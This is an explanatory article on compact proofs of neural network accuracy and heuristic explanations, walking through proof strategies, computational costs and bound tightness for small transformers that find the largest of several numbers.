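# Compact proofs of model performance and heuristic explanations of neural networks

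## What are compact proofs and heuristic explanations, and what problem do they address?

A compact proof is a mathematical proof that a particular trained neural network performs at or above a stated level, for example that it gives the right answer on at least 95% of all possible inputs. The proof is compact because checking it takes far less computation than running the network on every input. It achieves this by using knowledge from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a trained network's internal numbers to find out what algorithm the network runs. A heuristic explanation uses the same kind of knowledge to produce a best estimate of the network's performance, without a guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced compact proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation,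 develops heuristic explanations.

Compact proofs and heuristic explanations both respond to a weakness of ordinary testing. Developers usually judge a network by running it on a sample of inputs and counting the good outputs. This works well for average behaviour, where a few thousand random inputs are enough to measure accuracy to within a couple of percentage points, but it can easily miss rare failures. If a network fails on one input in ten million, a test on 100,000 random inputs will miss the failure about 99 times out of 100. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a developer who wants to train a model until it almost never produces a catastrophic output. The developer needs to know how probable such an output still is, and random sampling estimates that probability extremely slowly when catastrophes are rare.

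Testing also doesn't explain the result. Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, makes this point in *Returning to ARC*. He can measure how often a current language model solves random maths problems, but he cannot predict that rate from how the model works. Because nobody understands why the model succeeds, nobody can say which changes to its inputs would make it fail.

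Checking every input would catch the rare failures, but all except the smallest models have too many inputs to check. Gross and colleagues worked with tiny networks that name the largest of K whole numbers, each between 0 and 63. With four numbers there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them takes about a minute, Jason Gross told Daniel Filan in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Every extra number multiplies the work by at least 64. For twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly 2¹⁴⁸ floating-point operations (FLOPs, single additions or multiplications), about 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

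### What goes on inside a network

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and whole numbers in the toy task above. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then transforms these vectors, mainly by multiplying them by matrices. The entries of the matrices are the network's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. At the end, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could output, and its answer is the token with the highest logit. Proving that a network is right on some input therefore means proving that the correct token's logit is higher than all the others.

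An attention head moves information between positions in the sequence. At each position, it computes a score for every token available to it, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. Researchers divide its weights into the QK circuit, which determines how much attention each token receives, and the OV circuit, which determines what the head passes on from the tokens it attends to. Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which work on each position separately. An MLP multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to every entry (often one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The non-linear function makes proofs harder because the result depends on which entries are negative; without it, the two matrices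 would combine into one that a mathematician could study directly. The networks in the 2024 experiments had one attention head and no MLP.

A matrix has rank one if every row is a multiple of the same row, as in a multiplication table. A 64-by-64 matrix has 4,096 entries, but if it has rank one, 128 numbers describe it, one for each row and column. A nearly rank-one matrix is a rank-one matrix plus small leftovers. The standard way to check for this is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and gives the size of each. In the four-number networks, Gross and colleagues decomposed the matrix that sets how strongly one token attends to another. The largest piece had a size of about 7,800 and the next about 13. So 128 numbers capture nearly everything that matrix does, and a proof writer can work with those and handle the leftovers separately.

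### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

The theorems that Gross and colleagues prove all have one form:

> E[ *f*(*l*, *M*(*t*)) ] ≥ *b*, where the pair (*l*, *t*) comes from the distribution *D*

*M* is the network with its weights fixed, *t* is an input and *l* is the correct answer to it. The function *f* scores the network's output against the correct answer, *D* assigns a probability to each pair of *t* and *l*, and E is the average over *D*. If *f* gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left-hand side is the network's accuracy, and the theorem gives *b* as a lower bound on it. In the experiments, *D* gives every possible input the same probability.

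The theorem above is about one trained network's behaviour over the whole distribution, unlike most earlier attempts to prove things about neural networks. Formal verification had mostly dealt with local robustness, meaning that small changes to a given input leave the output unchanged. Another line of work, in learning theory, bounds how well a training procedure tends to perform.

The theorem still concerns average performance, and Filan objected that an average seems the wrong thing to bound if the worry is rare disasters. A network with a proven accuracy of 99.9% may fail on one input in a thousand, and those may be the inputs that matter. Gross replied that the proofs sort the inputs into cases, bound the worst outcome within each case, and then combine the cases according to their probabilities. Someone worried about a particular region of inputs can use the same proof strategy but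 give that region more weight, or ask for a bound on the number of failures. He added that the resulting bounds might be much worse.

The proof has a computational part, *C*, and a non-computational part, *Q*. *C* is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number. *Q* is an argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true average score. Running *C* on the actual network gives *b*, and the proof consists of *Q* together with the record of that run. Gross's team writes *C* in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and *Q* with pen and paper.

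Suppose a researcher studies a four-number network and concludes that the order of the first three numbers hardly matters. *C* could first calculate from the weights the most that reordering those numbers could shift one logit relative to another. It could then run the network once for each group of inputs that differ only in that order, and count the group as correct only if the right answer's logit exceeds every other by more than that amount. This saves up to five runs out of six. *Q* would be the argument that this count can never exceed the true number of right answers. If the order actually matters a great deal, the calculated shift is large, few groups pass, and *C* returns a low number. A wrong interpretation can therefore weaken the bound but can't make it false, because *Q* holds for all weights.

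The interpretation in this illustration is built into the program. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which gives a framework for judging work in mechanistic interpretability, treats it as a separate input instead. A verifier program takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. The bound should be as tight as possible, and the verifier should use as little computation as possible.

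The proofs still have one gap, because *Q* concerns exact real numbers while computers round. Gross and colleagues explain how to close it but leave that to future work, so nobody has yet machine-checked these proofs from end to end.

### Length, tightness and the baseline without understanding

A good proof is short and gives a tight bound, but there is a trade-off between the two. Bound tightness is the proved bound divided by the true accuracy, so a tightness of 1 means that the bound equals the true accuracy. A bound near 0% is vacuous, meaning that it is true but gives almost no information. Proof length is, in principle, the length of *Q* plus the length of the record of running *C*. But *Q* is much shorter than even the list of the network's weights, so Gross and colleagues ignore it and measure length by the amount of computation needed to run *C*. They report this in FLOPs and also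 as a growth rate (how quickly it rises as the network and its inputs get larger).

Proof length includes only the computation needed to check a proof, not the months a researcher spends studying the network or any computation used to search for the proof. For example, if *C* uses the SVD of a matrix, proof length includes the work of confirming that the factors have the required form and multiply back to the original matrix, but not the work of finding them. Similarly, multiplying two large primes to confirm a factorisation is quick, however long it took to find them. This convention makes sense if length is meant to reflect how much work an explanation saves someone who already has it, because including the search would also measure the searcher's skill and luck. However, a proof has no practical use if nobody can find it, and a short proof length doesn't indicate whether anyone could find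 such a proof for a larger network.

Two proofs are always available for any network. One shows that its accuracy is at least 0%, which takes no computation. The other, the brute-force proof, runs the network on every input and gives its exact accuracy. Between them, the accuracy that can be proved rises in a straight line with the number of inputs run, until it reaches the true accuracy and stays flat. For example, running the network on half of the inputs proves an accuracy of at least 50% if it answers them all correctly, and running it on three quarters proves at least 75%. The inputs can be chosen to be ones the network gets right, because choosing them is part of finding the proof.

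Testing the network on a random half of the inputs would give a very close estimate of its accuracy. But a proof that covers only those inputs can't rule out the network failing on all the others, so the accuracy it proves can include only the inputs it covers.

Gross calls the straight line the baseline of no understanding. To get above it, a proof has to cover some inputs without running the network on each one, and it can do that only by relying on some fact about the network that ties those inputs to others. In the four-number experiment, one strategy proved an accuracy of about 95% with roughly a four-millionth of the computation that brute force needs. With that little computation, the straight line is practically at zero.

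### An estimate in place of a guarantee

A proof about a network has to hold however badly the network's unexplained parts might combine. If a thousand small leftover terms could all push in the same direction, the proof has to allow for that, even if they almost cancel in the real network. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives this as the reason for thinking that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A heuristic explanation starts from the structure people have found, assumes by default that there is no more (ARC calls this the presumption of independence), and calculates a best guess. The guess may be too high or too low, and it can change if someone points out further structure. ARC hopes, but has not proved, that a sufficiently thorough search for structure will make the conclusions robust.

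A heuristic estimate has to be derived from the model's weights, not from sampling its behaviour. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher gives the rule as never assuming that behaviour you have not seen resembles behaviour you have seen. Much as in a proof, good results on a hundred random inputs don't justify expecting good results on the rest. This approach is attractive for safety because it might let one estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic without having any examples of it doing so.

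The two approaches are closely connected. ARC funded the 2024 project on compact proofs, and Gross and colleagues thank Christiano for providing its initial support. When the paper came out, ARC called it a "useful springboard towards alternatives" and said provable guarantees for large networks were unworkable in the long term. At the same time, it released a draft by Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, that gave a heuristic explanation of the same kind of network. The draft's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. Gross and colleagues had themselves suggested heuristic guarantees for the typical case as one way to handle leftover terms. ARC has since narrowed its aim, and from 2025 it has focused on estimating networks' behavior at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

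## How does understanding a small transformer shorten a proof about its accuracy?

Gross and colleagues chose the task of finding the largest of K numbers because they wanted the simplest setting for testing whether any proof can be shorter than brute force. They mostly used sequences of four numbers (K = 4), the longest for which they could still run every input and compare each proved bound with the exact accuracy.

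### The network and its five matrices

Each network has one layer, with one attention head and no MLP. Its width is 32, meaning that it represents each of the 64 possible tokens as a vector of 32 numbers. It adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the sequence. The network gives its answer at the last position, so the head computes its attention scores by comparing every token with the last one, called the query token.

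The team trained 151 of these networks, each from a different random seed. Each training run used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs, and took under one CPU-hour. On average the trained networks answer 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly, so they must have learned a rule that works on sequences they never saw.

With so few parts, the network's output is a simple sum:

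> logits = (attention proportions × OV circuit) + direct path

The QK circuit sets the attention proportions, and the direct path is the route by which the query token's own vector skips the head and goes straight to the output. The researchers also separated the effect of which tokens are present from the effect of where they stand. This leaves five matrices, which a computer can calculate from the weights once and then reuse:

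- the token part of the QK circuit (64 by 64), which gives the attention score of every token for every query token
- the position part of the QK circuit (64 by 4), which adjusts that score for each position
- the token part of the OV circuit (64 by 64), which gives the effect of attending to each token on each logit
- the position part of the OV circuit (4 by 64), which adjusts that effect for each position
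- the direct path (64 by 64), which gives the effect of each query token on each logit.

### How the network finds the largest number

The team worked out the algorithm by inspecting one network closely and then checked summary statistics for all 151. They used ordinary interpretability tools, mainly heatmaps of the five matrices and singular value decompositions, and wrote the proofs afterwards. *Evaluating Explanations* likewise describes compact proofs as a way to judge explanations obtained by other means.

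The token part of the QK circuit is the nearly rank-one matrix described in the previous section. On the query side, the entries of its one large component are all close to 1/8, so the query token hardly affects the attention scores. On the key side, the entries rise steadily with the size of the token, and the attention score increases by about 1.24 from each number to the next.

The softmax function turns scores into attention proportions by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total of the results. Increasing a score by 1.24 multiplies its attention, relative to the other numbers, by *e*^1.24, or about 3.4. If the two largest numbers in a sequence are 50 and 47, the head gives 50 about 40 times as much attention as 47. If they are 50 and 49, it gives 50 only 3.4 times as much, or roughly 77% of their combined attention.

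The token part of the OV circuit copies the number the model attends to. For every number above about 6, attending to it raises its own logit more than any other. On average, the matching logit ends up about 22 points above the others. Copying is unreliable for the smallest numbers, but that matters only when all four numbers in the sequence are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs.

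The other three matrices contribute little. Setting the position part of the QK circuit to zero changes the average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%. The position part of the OV circuit is also negligible, and the entries of the direct path have an average size of about 2.5. So the network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

### Assuming the worst about the unexplained parts

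Interpretability researchers usually test a claim like this by ablation. They replace the parts of the network that are unimportant according to the explanation, for example with zeros or average values, and check whether performance holds up. Zeroing the position part of the QK circuit was one such test. The network works well with those zeros, which is good evidence for the claim but not a proof about how the network behaves with the original values.

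A proof can use pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained parts of the network with whatever values would hurt performance most. If the network still answers correctly with those values, it must answer correctly with the real ones.

Doing this separately for every input would save no work. The researchers therefore sort the inputs into groups and give each group a few stand-ins, called relaxed inputs. A relaxed input need not be a possible sequence. It might combine the attention from one arrangement of the tokens with the output effects from another, as long as it is at least as hard for the network as every real input in its group. The pen-and-paper argument, *Q*, shows where in each group the hardest cases must lie. The program, *C*, then only has to evaluate those few cases using the network's weights.

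Understanding the transformer shortens the proof by allowing larger groups of inputs, which need fewer stand-ins. It also determines how far the bound falls below the true accuracy, because *C* will reject inputs that the network gets right if their stand-in is much harder than they are.

### Brute force and the counting of operations

The brute-force proof, which runs the network on all 16,777,216 sequences, takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, or about 140 trillion. This number grows as *v*^(*k*+1) × *k* × *d*, where *v* is the number of possible tokens, *k* is the length of the sequence and *d* is the width of the network.

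The researchers estimate FLOPs by running their code on "phantom tensors", which are arrays that have a shape but no contents. Each matrix addition or multiplication adds its usual number of FLOPs to a running total, while a singular value decomposition adds only the FLOPs needed to check it.

These counts are approximate, and how much shorter a proof is than brute force depends on how one counts. With the network's sizes put in, the growth formulas give 2³⁷ operations for brute force and 2²² for the cubic proof described below, so the cubic proof is about 33,000 times shorter. By estimated FLOPs, it is about four million times shorter. The two figures can differ because growth formulas leave out constant factors.

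### The cubic proof

The computation for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the number of tokens. The proof relies on little more than the split into separate paths and the fact that the tokens matter far more than their order.

For the network to answer correctly, the logit of every wrong answer must stay below that of the largest number. Each token in the sequence pushes the network towards or away from a given wrong answer, and the head averages these pushes in proportion to attention. An average can't exceed its largest term, so a proof can easily cover the worst case by assuming that the head puts all its attention on the most harmful token. This gives a valid but useless accuracy bound of 0%, because a head that ignores the largest number always gives the wrong answer. A useful proof has to account for how the tokens determine the attention.

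Gross and colleagues do this with what they call pure sequences. A pure sequence contains at most three different tokens: the largest number, the query token and one smaller number, the filler. The sequence (50, 48, 47, 20) is not pure because it has two fillers, 48 and 47. Replacing either filler with the other gives the pure sequences (50, 48, 48, 20) and (50, 47, 47, 20). The team proved that if the network is right on the pure versions of a sequence, it is right on the sequence itself.

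They prove this with some algebra on the signs of differences, but there is a shorter way to see it. Give each token a weight *w*, which is *e* to the power of its attention score, and a push *u* towards the wrong answer. Let *C* be the total of *w* × *u* for the tokens that stay the same, here 50 and 20, and let *D* be the total of their weights. (This *C* is just a number, not the program.) The average push is then:

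> with two 48s: (*C* + 2*w*₄₈*u*₄₈) / (*D* + 2*w*₄₈)
>
> with two 47s: (*C* + 2*w*₄₇*u*₄₇) / (*D* + 2*w*₄₇)
>
> with one of each: (*C* + *w*₄₈*u*₄₈ + *w*₄₇*u*₄₇) / (*D* + *w*₄₈ + *w*₄₇)

The numerator and denominator of the last fraction are each halfway between those of the other two. If the denominators are positive, a fraction like this lies between the two it came from. So the mixed sequence is never worse than the worse of the two pure ones.

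For example, suppose *C* is −20 and *D* is 1, 48 has a weight of 0.08 and a push of 15, and 47 has a weight of 0.02 and a push of 10. The average push is about −15.2 with two 48s, −18.8 with two 47s and −16.9 with one of each. All three are negative, so the right answer scores higher each time. The same reasoning works when some positions attract more attention than others, except that the mixed fraction is no longer exactly halfway. For longer sequences, the replacement can be repeated until only one filler is left.

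Order needs separate treatment because position does have a small effect. The first three tokens can appear in up to six orders. The team proved that, for the attention scores, the worst order always keeps equal tokens together once the positions are ranked by how much attention they attract. That leaves two arrangements to check, with the fillers in either the most attended positions or the least attended ones. For the position part of the OV circuit, they assume that all attention goes to the worst position. No real input could behave like this, but the position effects are so small that the assumption weakens the bound only slightly.

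*C* now goes through every combination of largest number, query token, number of fillers and filler value. For four numbers there are 178,816 combinations, about one for every 94 possible inputs. The matrices are already calculated, so each combination takes only a few look-ups and a softmax over four scores.

The program then counts the inputs that the successful combinations cover. Suppose the largest number is 50, the query token is 20 and the other three places hold one 50 and two smaller numbers. There are 50 possible fillers, from 0 to 49. If the network passes the test with all of them, the proof covers all 3 × 50² = 7,500 ways to choose and place the two smaller numbers. If it fails with one filler, say 49, the proof covers 3 × 49² = 7,203 sequences and counts the other 297 as wrong, although the network may answer many of them correctly.

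The cubic proof uses about 2²⁵ FLOPs and gives an average lower bound of 95.3% on accuracy across the 151 networks, less than five percentage points below the true value.

### Getting below cubic cost

To go lower, a proof has to avoid both listing every combination of three tokens and looping over all 64 tokens for each of the 4,096 pairs. The more detailed findings about the network help here, particularly that attention rises steadily with the size of a number and hardly depends on the query token.

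Numbers well below the largest one in the input get so little attention that it barely matters which ones they are. In the network the team examined most closely, attending to the largest number usually puts the right logit at least 7 points ahead of every other. If a smaller number got the same attention, it could typically favour a wrong logit by as much as 43 points. But a number one step below the largest gets only about a third as much attention, which cuts the harm to about 13 points. The harm falls to about 1.1 points at three steps below and 0.3 at four.

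For each combination of largest number, query token and number of fillers, the proof sets a minimum gap between the largest number and the fillers, usually between 1 and 5. It groups together all fillers at least that far below the largest number and assumes the worst case for them. If any filler is closer than that, the proof counts the sequence as wrong, which happens for about 6.9% of sequences.

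The team's straightforward method for finding the best gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, although they think it would be easy to speed up. This search does not count towards proof length, because *C* receives a table of gaps and only has to check that they work.

Finding worst cases separately can shorten the proof. Some calculations combine three tokens even when the proof no longer lists all the sequences. For example, the direct path depends on the query token and the output, while the copying of the largest number depends on the largest number and the output. Adding the two exactly for every combination takes 64³ = 262,144 additions. The proof can instead find the worst direct-path value for each output over all query tokens and add that value to the copying effect, which takes only about 64² steps for each part.

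The drawback is that the proof now treats every query token as if it were the worst one. The sub-cubic proofs treat the fillers similarly. They combine the attention paid to the filler that draws the most away from the largest number with the effect on the output of the most harmful filler, even if those are two different numbers.

Adding separate worst cases can give an upper limit that is far too pessimistic, and the mean+diff trick makes it much tighter. Let *f*(*q*, *o*) be the push towards a wrong output *o* from the direct path when the query token is *q*, and let *g*(*o*, *m*) be the push towards *o* from attending to the largest number *m*. The proof needs an upper limit on *f* + *g*. The simple method adds the largest value of *f* to the largest value of *g*, but these may belong to different outputs, a combination that never occurs.

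The trick starts by averaging *f* over all query tokens, which gives one number *f̄*(*o*) for each output. The sum can then be rearranged:

> *f*(*q*, *o*) + *g*(*o*, *m*) = [*f̄*(*o*) + *g*(*o*, *m*)] + [*f*(*q*, *o*) − *f̄*(*o*)]

Neither bracket can exceed its own largest value, so the largest value of the first plus the largest value of the second is a valid upper limit. Each bracket involves only two variables, so the calculation stays cheap. This made-up case has two outputs, two query tokens and two possible largest numbers:

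| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, query token 1 | 5 | −8 |
| Direct path, query token 2 | 7 | −4 |
| Copying, largest number 1 | −12 | −1 |
| Copying, largest number 2 | −10 | 1 |

The true worst case is −3, which occurs for both outputs (7 − 10 and −4 + 1). It is negative, so the network is right. The simple method adds 7 and 1 to get 8, so it can't show this. With the trick, the direct-path averages are 6 for output A and −6 for output B. Adding the copying effects gives at most −4. No direct-path value exceeds its average by more than 2, so the limit is −2, which is close to the true worst case and still negative.

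The rearrangement is valid whatever the numbers are, but it helps only if *f* varies much less with the query token than with the output. Otherwise it can make the bound worse. A proof writer who understands how the network works can tell where to use it. In the four-number networks, the rearrangement raised the average bound of the plain sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% without a noticeable increase in FLOPs.

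**Low-rank approximation and the max row-diff trick.** Most of the remaining computation is multiplying out the large matrices. The token part of the QK circuit is a product of four smaller matrices and is almost rank one, so the proof can calculate the rank-one piece exactly with little computation and bound the leftover matrix. Attention depends on the spread within a row, meaning how much higher one token's score can be than another's for the same query token. By a standard result, the spread within any row of the leftover matrix is at most √2 times that matrix's largest singular value, which is the size of its largest rank-one piece.

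The max row-diff trick usually gives a tighter bound. For a product of two matrices *A* and *B*, the difference between entries *i* and *j* in row *r* is the sum over *k* of *A*ᵣₖ × (*B*ₖᵢ − *B*ₖⱼ). Each term is at most the absolute value of *A*ᵣₖ times the largest difference between two entries in row *k* of *B*. The bound therefore requires only the largest difference in each row of *B* and the entries of *A*. For a 64-by-32 matrix times a 32-by-64 matrix, this takes about 4,000 steps, compared with roughly 131,000 multiplications for the full product.

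The trick loses accuracy because it ignores signs. Suppose a row of *A* is (2, −1) and the rows of *B* are (1, 4) and (0, 3). The product is (2, 5), with a spread of 3. The trick gives a limit of 2 × 3 + 1 × 3 = 9, because it doesn't account for the two terms partly cancelling.

The bounds are much tighter when the proof uses better methods than the singular-value limit alone. With the low-rank approximation for the QK circuit, the average bound rises from 28.4% to 67.5%. For the direct path, the bound rises from about 0.0003%, which is vacuous, to 63.3%.

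The team found no comparable shortcut for the OV circuit. Its token part copies each number to its own logit, so it has large entries all along the diagonal and is far from rank one. All of their proofs multiply out the OV circuit in full.

### What each proof achieved

The bounds below are averages over the 151 four-number networks. The FLOPs are rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Growth in cost | Estimated FLOPs | Proved accuracy |
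|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | *v*^(*k*+1)*kd* | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Cubic | *v*³*k*² | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | *v*²*k*² + *v*²*d* | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | *v*²*k*² + *v*²*d* | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Low-rank QK circuit | *v*²*k*² + *vd*² + *v*²*d* | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct path | *v*²*k*² + *vd* + *v*²*d* | 2²¹ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank QK circuit and direct path | *v*²*k*² + *vd*² + *vd* + *v*²*d* | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
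| Quadratic QK circuit | *v*²*k*² + *vd* + *v*²*d* | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Quadratic QK circuit and direct path | *v*²*k*² + *vd* + *v*²*d* | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

Moving from brute force to the cubic proof is by far the best tradeoff, since it removes almost all the computation and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The plain sub-cubic proof needs about a sixteenth of the cubic proof's computation, but it lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

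Below that, the FLOP count barely changes. The low-rank and quadratic proofs reduce the computation needed for the QK circuit or the direct path, but they all keep the *v*²*d* term for the OV circuit. The low-rank QK proof has a higher FLOP count than the plain sub-cubic one. Its count grows more slowly with network size, but a network with 64 tokens and a width of 32 is too small to show this advantage.

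The two quadratic proofs handle the QK circuit by applying the max row-diff trick repeatedly through the chain of matrices, without multiplying them together. Their bounds fall to about 30% because the worst cases of the small leftover terms build up along the chain.

These rows summarise a larger set of 102 proof strategies. Two are the brute-force and cubic proofs. The other 100 are sub-cubic and come from combining three choices:

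- ten ways to limit the leftover part of the attention scores: two calculate it in full, five use the singular-value limit or the max row-diff trick after multiplying some of the matrices together, and three use the trick repeatedly without multiplying them out
- five ways to handle the direct path: two multiply it out and three do not
- whether or not to use the mean+diff trick when combining attention with the other effects.

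The researchers ran these strategies on the 151 networks. A badly chosen strategy can only give a low bound, so it is safe to try many.

### Longer sequences and more tokens

To test whether their proof strategies worked beyond the networks that inspired them, Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, 151 for each of four new settings, and applied the strategies to them.

| Numbers in the sequence | Possible tokens | Brute-force FLOPs | Cubic FLOPs | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
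|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 64 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 64 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 2⁹⁶ | 2³¹ | 88.2% | 62.2% |
| 20 | 64 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

Going from four numbers to twenty multiplies the computation needed for brute force by about 2¹⁰¹, but that needed for the cubic proof by only about 16. The cubic proofs for 5, 10 and 20 numbers took less than two minutes. The brute-force figures for the new settings are estimates of the computation a full run would need. The true accuracies, all between 99.5% and 99.9%, are estimates from importance sampling, a form of random testing that draws some inputs more often and corrects for it afterwards. The proved bounds do not depend on these accuracy estimates.

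The bounds get weaker as the sequences get longer. One likely reason is that with twenty numbers between 0 and 63, the second-largest is often very close to the largest, which is when the network's attention is most divided and the proofs have to assume the most. Even so, the 88% bound for twenty-number sequences is far higher than anyone could prove by running inputs one by one.

This is good evidence that the proof strategies carry over to larger inputs. It is weaker evidence about other networks, because all 755 networks studied have the same architecture and learned the same task. The researchers say that their convexity theorems should apply to tasks in which a network must retrieve one element from a sequence. Other tasks would need a new interpretation and new theorems.

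## Does a shorter proof show a better explanation?

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to prove things about neural networks and gradually became a way to grade explanations of them. Such a grade would be useful because an explanation can sound right and still be wrong. OpenAI, for example, used one language model to describe another's neurons, and Gross found it hard to say how much to trust the descriptions. If the first model had to produce a proof of performance instead, researchers could judge its understanding by the length of the proof and the tightness of the bound.

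A proof's length and the tightness of its bound can show how good an explanation is only if they reflect understanding of the network. Gross and colleagues claim that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding, and that, among proofs of equal length, a more faithful interpretation (one closer to what the network does inside) gives a tighter bound.

### Counting what a proof leaves unexplained

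To test the claim about length, the researchers used unexplained dimensionality to measure how much understanding a proof uses. This is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the model's behaviour fully, if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure are correct. A lower number means the proof uses more understanding.

A proof's unexplained dimensions come from the parts of the network it treats as black boxes, where it computes an output for every possible input, and not from the white-box parts, where it relies on some stated structure. For example, if a black box takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers, a table of 2 × 64 = 128 numbers describes it completely, so it has 128 unexplained dimensions. The total for a proof is the sum over its black boxes.

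The brute-force proof treats the whole network as one black box that maps each of 64⁴ sequences to 64 logits. This leaves 64⁴ × 64 = 2³⁰ unexplained dimensions, or about a billion. The cubic proof assumes that the output comes from five matrices combined in a known way, and treats each matrix as a black box. The three 64-by-64 matrices contain 12,288 numbers and the two position matrices contain 512, for a total of 12,800, or 2¹⁴ to the nearest power of two. For sequences of twenty numbers, the brute-force figure rises to 2¹²⁶, but the cubic figure still rounds to 2¹⁴ because only the two small position matrices grow.

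| Proof (four-number networks) | Unexplained dimensions | Estimated FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank QK circuit | 2¹² | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank QK circuit and direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic QK circuit | 2¹² | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic QK circuit and direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ |

FLOPs and unexplained dimensions both fall enormously between brute force and the cubic proof, and a little more between the cubic and sub-cubic proofs. Within the sub-cubic group there is no clear relationship. The low-rank QK proof leaves fewer dimensions unexplained than the plain sub-cubic proof, yet it takes more FLOPs. Using a low-rank approximation for the direct path as well, which relies on more of the interpretation, raises the reported number of unexplained dimensions back from 2¹² to 2¹³. Rounding to powers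 of two may exaggerate these differences, but the correlation depends on the gaps between brute force, the cubic proof and everything else. Gross and colleagues call it only suggestive.

Part of the correlation is also built into the measure. A proof has to compute every number in its black boxes, so a proof with a billion unexplained dimensions can't be short. Having few unexplained dimensions doesn't guarantee a short proof, though. The cubic proof has only 12,800, but it takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs because it combines those numbers in 178,816 ways.

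The same team devised both the measure and the proofs. Lawrence Chan, one of the researchers, developed unexplained dimensionality to make the paper's message clearer. Gross told Filan that he found the proofs by choosing a length to aim for, such as cubic in the number of tokens, and then working out how much of the network's variation he could capture within that length. Proofs found this way show that understanding was enough to shorten them, but they can't show that it was necessary. Gross believes that finding reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it would have to understand the network, though the paper does not prove this.

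Proof length is also a coarse measure of understanding. By far the largest reduction in length, from brute force to the cubic proof, requires very little understanding. Gross said that the proof only has to use the fact that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token. For this step, it doesn't matter that the token is the largest one. Some of what the team knows about the network doesn't shorten any proof. For example, the attention scores rise almost linearly with the size of the number, but none of the proofs use the linearity. Gross and colleagues remark that an automated search for compact proofs might therefore never find that kind of detail.

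### What the team could and couldn't shorten

The OV circuit is the best example of a lack of understanding going together with a lack of compression. Every proof multiplies it out in full, and Gross and colleagues think this is partly because they don't know how it copies. A matrix that copied all 64 tokens perfectly, raising only the matching logit each time, would need rank 64, but the network is only 32 numbers wide, so its OV circuit has rank at most 32. The matching logit is still the largest for almost every token, and the team has no short explanation or proof of this.

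A proof can provide understanding, as it did for the direct path. The researchers replaced every row of the direct path's matrix with the average row, and the bound hardly changed. Each row belongs to a different query token, so the direct path must have nearly the same effect whichever token comes last.

They also suggest running many strategies on each network to see which gives the tightest bound. For example, the max row-diff trick sometimes works better on the direct path after the proof has separated out a component that all the query tokens share. This indicates that the token vectors have a strong common component, which the network's output matrix does not filter out well.

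These are small discoveries. A heatmap of the direct path already shows that the path mostly favours larger numbers whatever the query token is, and Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. So there is better evidence that short proofs use an understanding of the model than that they provide one.

### Faithfulness at a fixed length

To test the claim about faithfulness, the researchers compared the 151 trained networks, which differ slightly from one another. Many of the sub-cubic proofs treat the token part of the QK circuit as a rank-one matrix, which is more accurate for some networks than for others. The researchers measured this accuracy by dividing the size of the matrix's largest rank-one piece by the size of the second largest, a ratio that averages about 620. A given proof strategy takes the same amount of computation on every network,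 so comparing networks under one strategy keeps proof length fixed.

The bounds were tighter in networks with a higher ratio. The trend was clearest for the proofs that limit the leftover part of the matrix by its largest singular value, where the best-fitting line was:

> bound tightness = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio

So if one network's ratio is 100 higher than another's, its bound tends to be about two percentage points tighter. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in tightness between networks (R² = 0.41). In the four other settings, the slope was also positive, and the R² values were 0.37, 0.23, 0.42 and 0.22.

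This relationship is modest, and it comes from the strategy that shows it best. It is also to be expected, because that strategy's allowance for error depends on the leftover part's largest singular value, which is roughly the second number in the ratio. The first number varies by only about 5% between networks and the second by more than 20%, so a high ratio mostly means a small leftover and therefore a small allowance for error. The result confirms that the bound gets worse as the interpretation gets less accurate. But it compares how well one interpretation fits many networks, whereas someone grading explanations would usually want to compare several interpretations of one network.

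Adding the mean+diff trick to the plain sub-cubic proof doubled its average bound on the same networks and left its length practically unchanged.

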